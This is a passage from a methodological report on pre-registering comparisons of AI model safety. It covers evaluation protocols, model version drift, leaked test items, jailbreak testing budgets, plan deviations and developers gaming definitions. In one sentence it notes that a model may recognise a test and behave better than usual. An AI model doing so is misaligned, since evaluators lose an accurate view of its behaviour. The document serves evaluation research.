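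PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro and colleagues, comes closest to a registration form. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluators register the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains any departures from the plan. One of the protocol's worked examples is a choice between two face-recognition systems, and it stops at the registration.

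But an evaluator could follow every step of PREP-Eval without deciding how many attempts an attacker gets. Carro and colleagues also leave out how to use the results to decide on deployment, because the acceptable error rate depends on the context. A 1% error rate may be fine for software that labels photographs but catastrophic for a self-driving car.

STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose in the reports they publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*) consulted 23 experts to develop it, initially for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It is more specific than PREP-Eval about the system and the judge. Developers should report the exact version, the safeguards active during testing, and whether they compared an automated judge with human graders or other automated ones. They should also report which results would show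 or rule out a dangerous ability, and whether they pre-registered the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong. STREAM covers reporting one model's results, so it has no rule for comparing two.

Evaluation Cards collect published information about models, benchmarks and test runs, and flag differences in setup that make scores hard to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, applied them to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no other party's score to check it against. The cards help readers judge whether two existing scores are comparable, but they don't cover commitments made before a run, which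 Reuel and colleagues leave to separate registration systems.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose disclosure rules for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim with its scope, its uncertainties and the evidence needed to check it, then assign it to one of three tiers. In the public tier, they would release the prompts, code, scoring rules and version identifiers, and the claim would get full weight. In the controlled tier, where publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the evidence, and the claim would get strong but qualified weight. In the restricted tier, where even confidential review isn't feasible, authors could mention the claim only as context and couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

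Judged by their own summary lists, the four instruments cover the eleven entries as follows.

| Entry | PREP-Eval | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Disclosure tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended use | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Versions, settings and safeguards | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Population of requests | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Attempts allowed | no | partly | no | no |
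| Harness | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Judge and its validation | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Primary measure and safer direction | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Margin and sample size | partly | partly | no | no |
| Refusals, errors and missing runs | no | no | no | no |
| Decision rule | partly | partly | no | no |
| Permitted wording | no | no | no | partly |

Most of the gaps are in the lower half, which covers how to get from a comparison to a verdict. For example, PREP-Eval and STREAM both cover uncertainty, but neither list includes a margin. A sensible approach would be to follow PREP-Eval's procedure, add the missing entries, report the results in as much detail as STREAM requires, and use the disclosure tiers to limit what anyone may conclude from secret evidence.

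### When a provider changes the model

Hosted models can change or be withdrawn while a registered definition stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four language models in September 2025 by having them decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check.

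Evaluators can at least make sure that the model doesn't change during the test. In Zhang's physics study, the software compared the version identifier in every reply with the registered one and stopped if they differed. This catches a replacement, but not a change to the filters or settings behind the same identifier. To look for such changes, evaluators could send a fixed set of extra requests at the beginning and end of the test and compare the failure rates. They shouldn't compare the exact wording of the answers, because it can change even when the model doesn't. When Xu and Chen ran one model on a second type of graphics processor, 58% of its outputs changed but their conclusions didn't.

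With an open-weight model, evaluators can keep the file and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. This completely fixes which model is being compared, but it doesn't fix the versions that other people modify or host.

An expiry date limits how long anyone can rely on the verdict. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period Facchini found. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider changes the model, rather than at fixed intervals. This works only if providers announce changes, so a fixed expiry date is still useful in case they don't.

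### When test items leak

A developer may train a model on public test items, on purpose or by accident, and the model's score is then weak evidence of how it will handle new requests. Evaluators can keep the items secret and publish only their hash (a digital fingerprint). *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* recorded a fingerprint of its test set before testing, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped the items, but it didn't file its plan with a public registry. Depositing both the plan and the items with an outside body that releases them on an agreed date would give stronger evidence of when they existed.

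A hash doesn't prove that the items are any good or that nobody else has seen them. Evaluators also have to send the items to the provider's computers to test a hosted model, so after the first test the items may no longer be secret. Evaluators should treat them as used unless the provider has agreed not to keep them.

Fresh items avoid this if the rule for generating them stays fixed. Deniz and colleagues built software that writes new harmful requests from a database of documented AI incidents. Each run uses the same rules with different random seeds, and automatic checks reject requests that stray from the topic. To measure whether two runs rank models alike, they use

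stability = (1 + τ) / 2

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if it is reversed and 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated.

Models differed more on the fresh requests than on the existing benchmarks. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model handled 93.8% of the fresh requests safely and the largest 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 points on the existing benchmarks. Some of the increase may arise because the software favours requests on which models disagree. This is useful for ranking models but unsuitable for A and B's registration, where a one-point margin has to mean a one-point difference on ordinary harmful requests. The evaluators should take a random sample of the valid items and save a copy of the database, since Deniz and colleagues' software queries its sources again on each run.

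### When attackers adapt

Any list of jailbreaks soon goes out of date, so a comparison that includes attacks should fix the testers' resources and let them choose their methods. Testers can then use a jailbreak published the day before without breaking the plan. For example, the evaluators could register that ten testers with stated experience each get 20 hours with model A and 20 with model B, and that the measure is the share of 50 harmful goals they achieve. Half the testers should start with A and half with B, because people will reuse what they learn on the first model.

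The claim has to state the attack budget. Even if model A resists attacks better than model B for 20 hours, B might do better against a criminal group that spends 2,000 hours. A new attack technique can also change which model ranks as safer a month later, which is another reason to give the claim an expiry date.

### Amendments and deviations

Plans sometimes need correcting, and an honest correction leaves the original in place. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* kept its frozen plans unedited and put corrections beside them. Two of the frozen files still begin with the words "Draft, not frozen". Under a similar rule in Zhang's physics study, a corrected plan gets a new version number and the results include a note about the change.

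An amendment should also state what the evaluators had already seen. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the researchers amended their plan twice before sealing the test set. They changed which comparisons were primary after a pilot, and after a human audit they stopped requiring the data to pass some checks and planned only to report the results. The second change loosened the plan, but they had not yet given any model a test item, so they couldn't have made the change to rescue a particular result.

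The registration needs a rule for deviations that occur after testing begins. Under Xu and Chen's unusually strict rule, any recorded deviation from the registered procedure would make every claim in the study descriptive. For their fourth study, in November 2026, they promised to commit a list of hashes of all their requests before a certain stage. They saved each request and its hash before sending it, but didn't commit the lists in advance. They disclosed this at the time without calling it a deviation. After they read the results, an independent review by Codex, an OpenAI coding tool, concluded that it was a deviation under their rule.

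They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but every result became descriptive, including the five of the 12 claims that had previously met their criteria.

A softer rule would have let the researchers decide whether the lapse mattered when they already knew which claims were at stake, although this penalty seems out of proportion to a lapse that changed no numbers. They acknowledge that they also adopted the strict reading after seeing the results. A and B's registration takes a middle course by penalising only departures that could change a response, a label or a count. Some cases will be debatable, and someone who hasn't seen the results should decide those.

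### Developers will train to the definition

If developers know the definition in advance, they can train their models to do well on it, which isn't always bad. If B's developer trains it to refuse every registered kind of harmful request, and B also refuses new requests of those kinds, it has become safer in the sense the definition describes.

A model's test score can improve more than its behaviour does. Held-back items prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they don't stop its developer from concentrating on the ten listed categories. Suppose those categories cover half of the harmful requests people make. If training cuts B's failure rate from 6% to 1% in them and leaves it at 6% elsewhere, the test will show 1% while the real rate is 3.5%. To prevent this, evaluators could register a longer list of categories and have an outside body draw ten at random after the developers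 have submitted their models. Held-back items also don't help if a model has learned a style of answer that the judge wrongly passes, or if it recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Human reviewers can catch the first problem by reading the responses, but they can't catch the second.

Definitions will need revising as developers adapt to them. Scheduled revisions are best, because a revision prompted by a surprising result looks much like choosing the measure after seeing the results.

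### Developers can test privately first

Model A's developer could run both models privately, discover that A wins with one attempt and loses with ten, and then register a comparison with one attempt. Readers could not tell why the developer chose that number.

Carro and colleagues describe a related practice, covert "post-registration", in which evaluators register a study they have already carried out. They argue that public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and existing results won't fit the changed plan. This would work well here if a reviewer insisted on ten attempts. But they also allow private registration, which gives outsiders no chance to comment.

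A comparison is better protected if an independent evaluator writes the plan, holds the items and publishes the result whatever it is. The developer then can't pick the number of attempts, run the exact test in advance or hide a loss. But it can still write similar requests from the published rule and find out roughly how its model will do. The more faithfully the items represent the stated population, the better these private tests will predict the result. This does little harm if the developer uses what it learns to fix its model, but more if it agrees only to comparisons it expects to win. Evaluators should therefore choose which models to compare and report any developer that declines.

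Xu and Chen acknowledge that registering before a model's release, as Thomas and colleagues did, is a higher standard than their own. But that timing restrains outsiders, not the model's developer.

An independent evaluator may still depend on developers for money or access, and can run private tests before registering just as a developer can. Keeping the test items secret also makes it harder for outsiders to notice bad ones, such as a harmless request labelled as harmful. A few auditors could inspect the items before the test, under a controlled review like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. The evaluators could then publish the items when the verdict expires, so that everyone else can check them.
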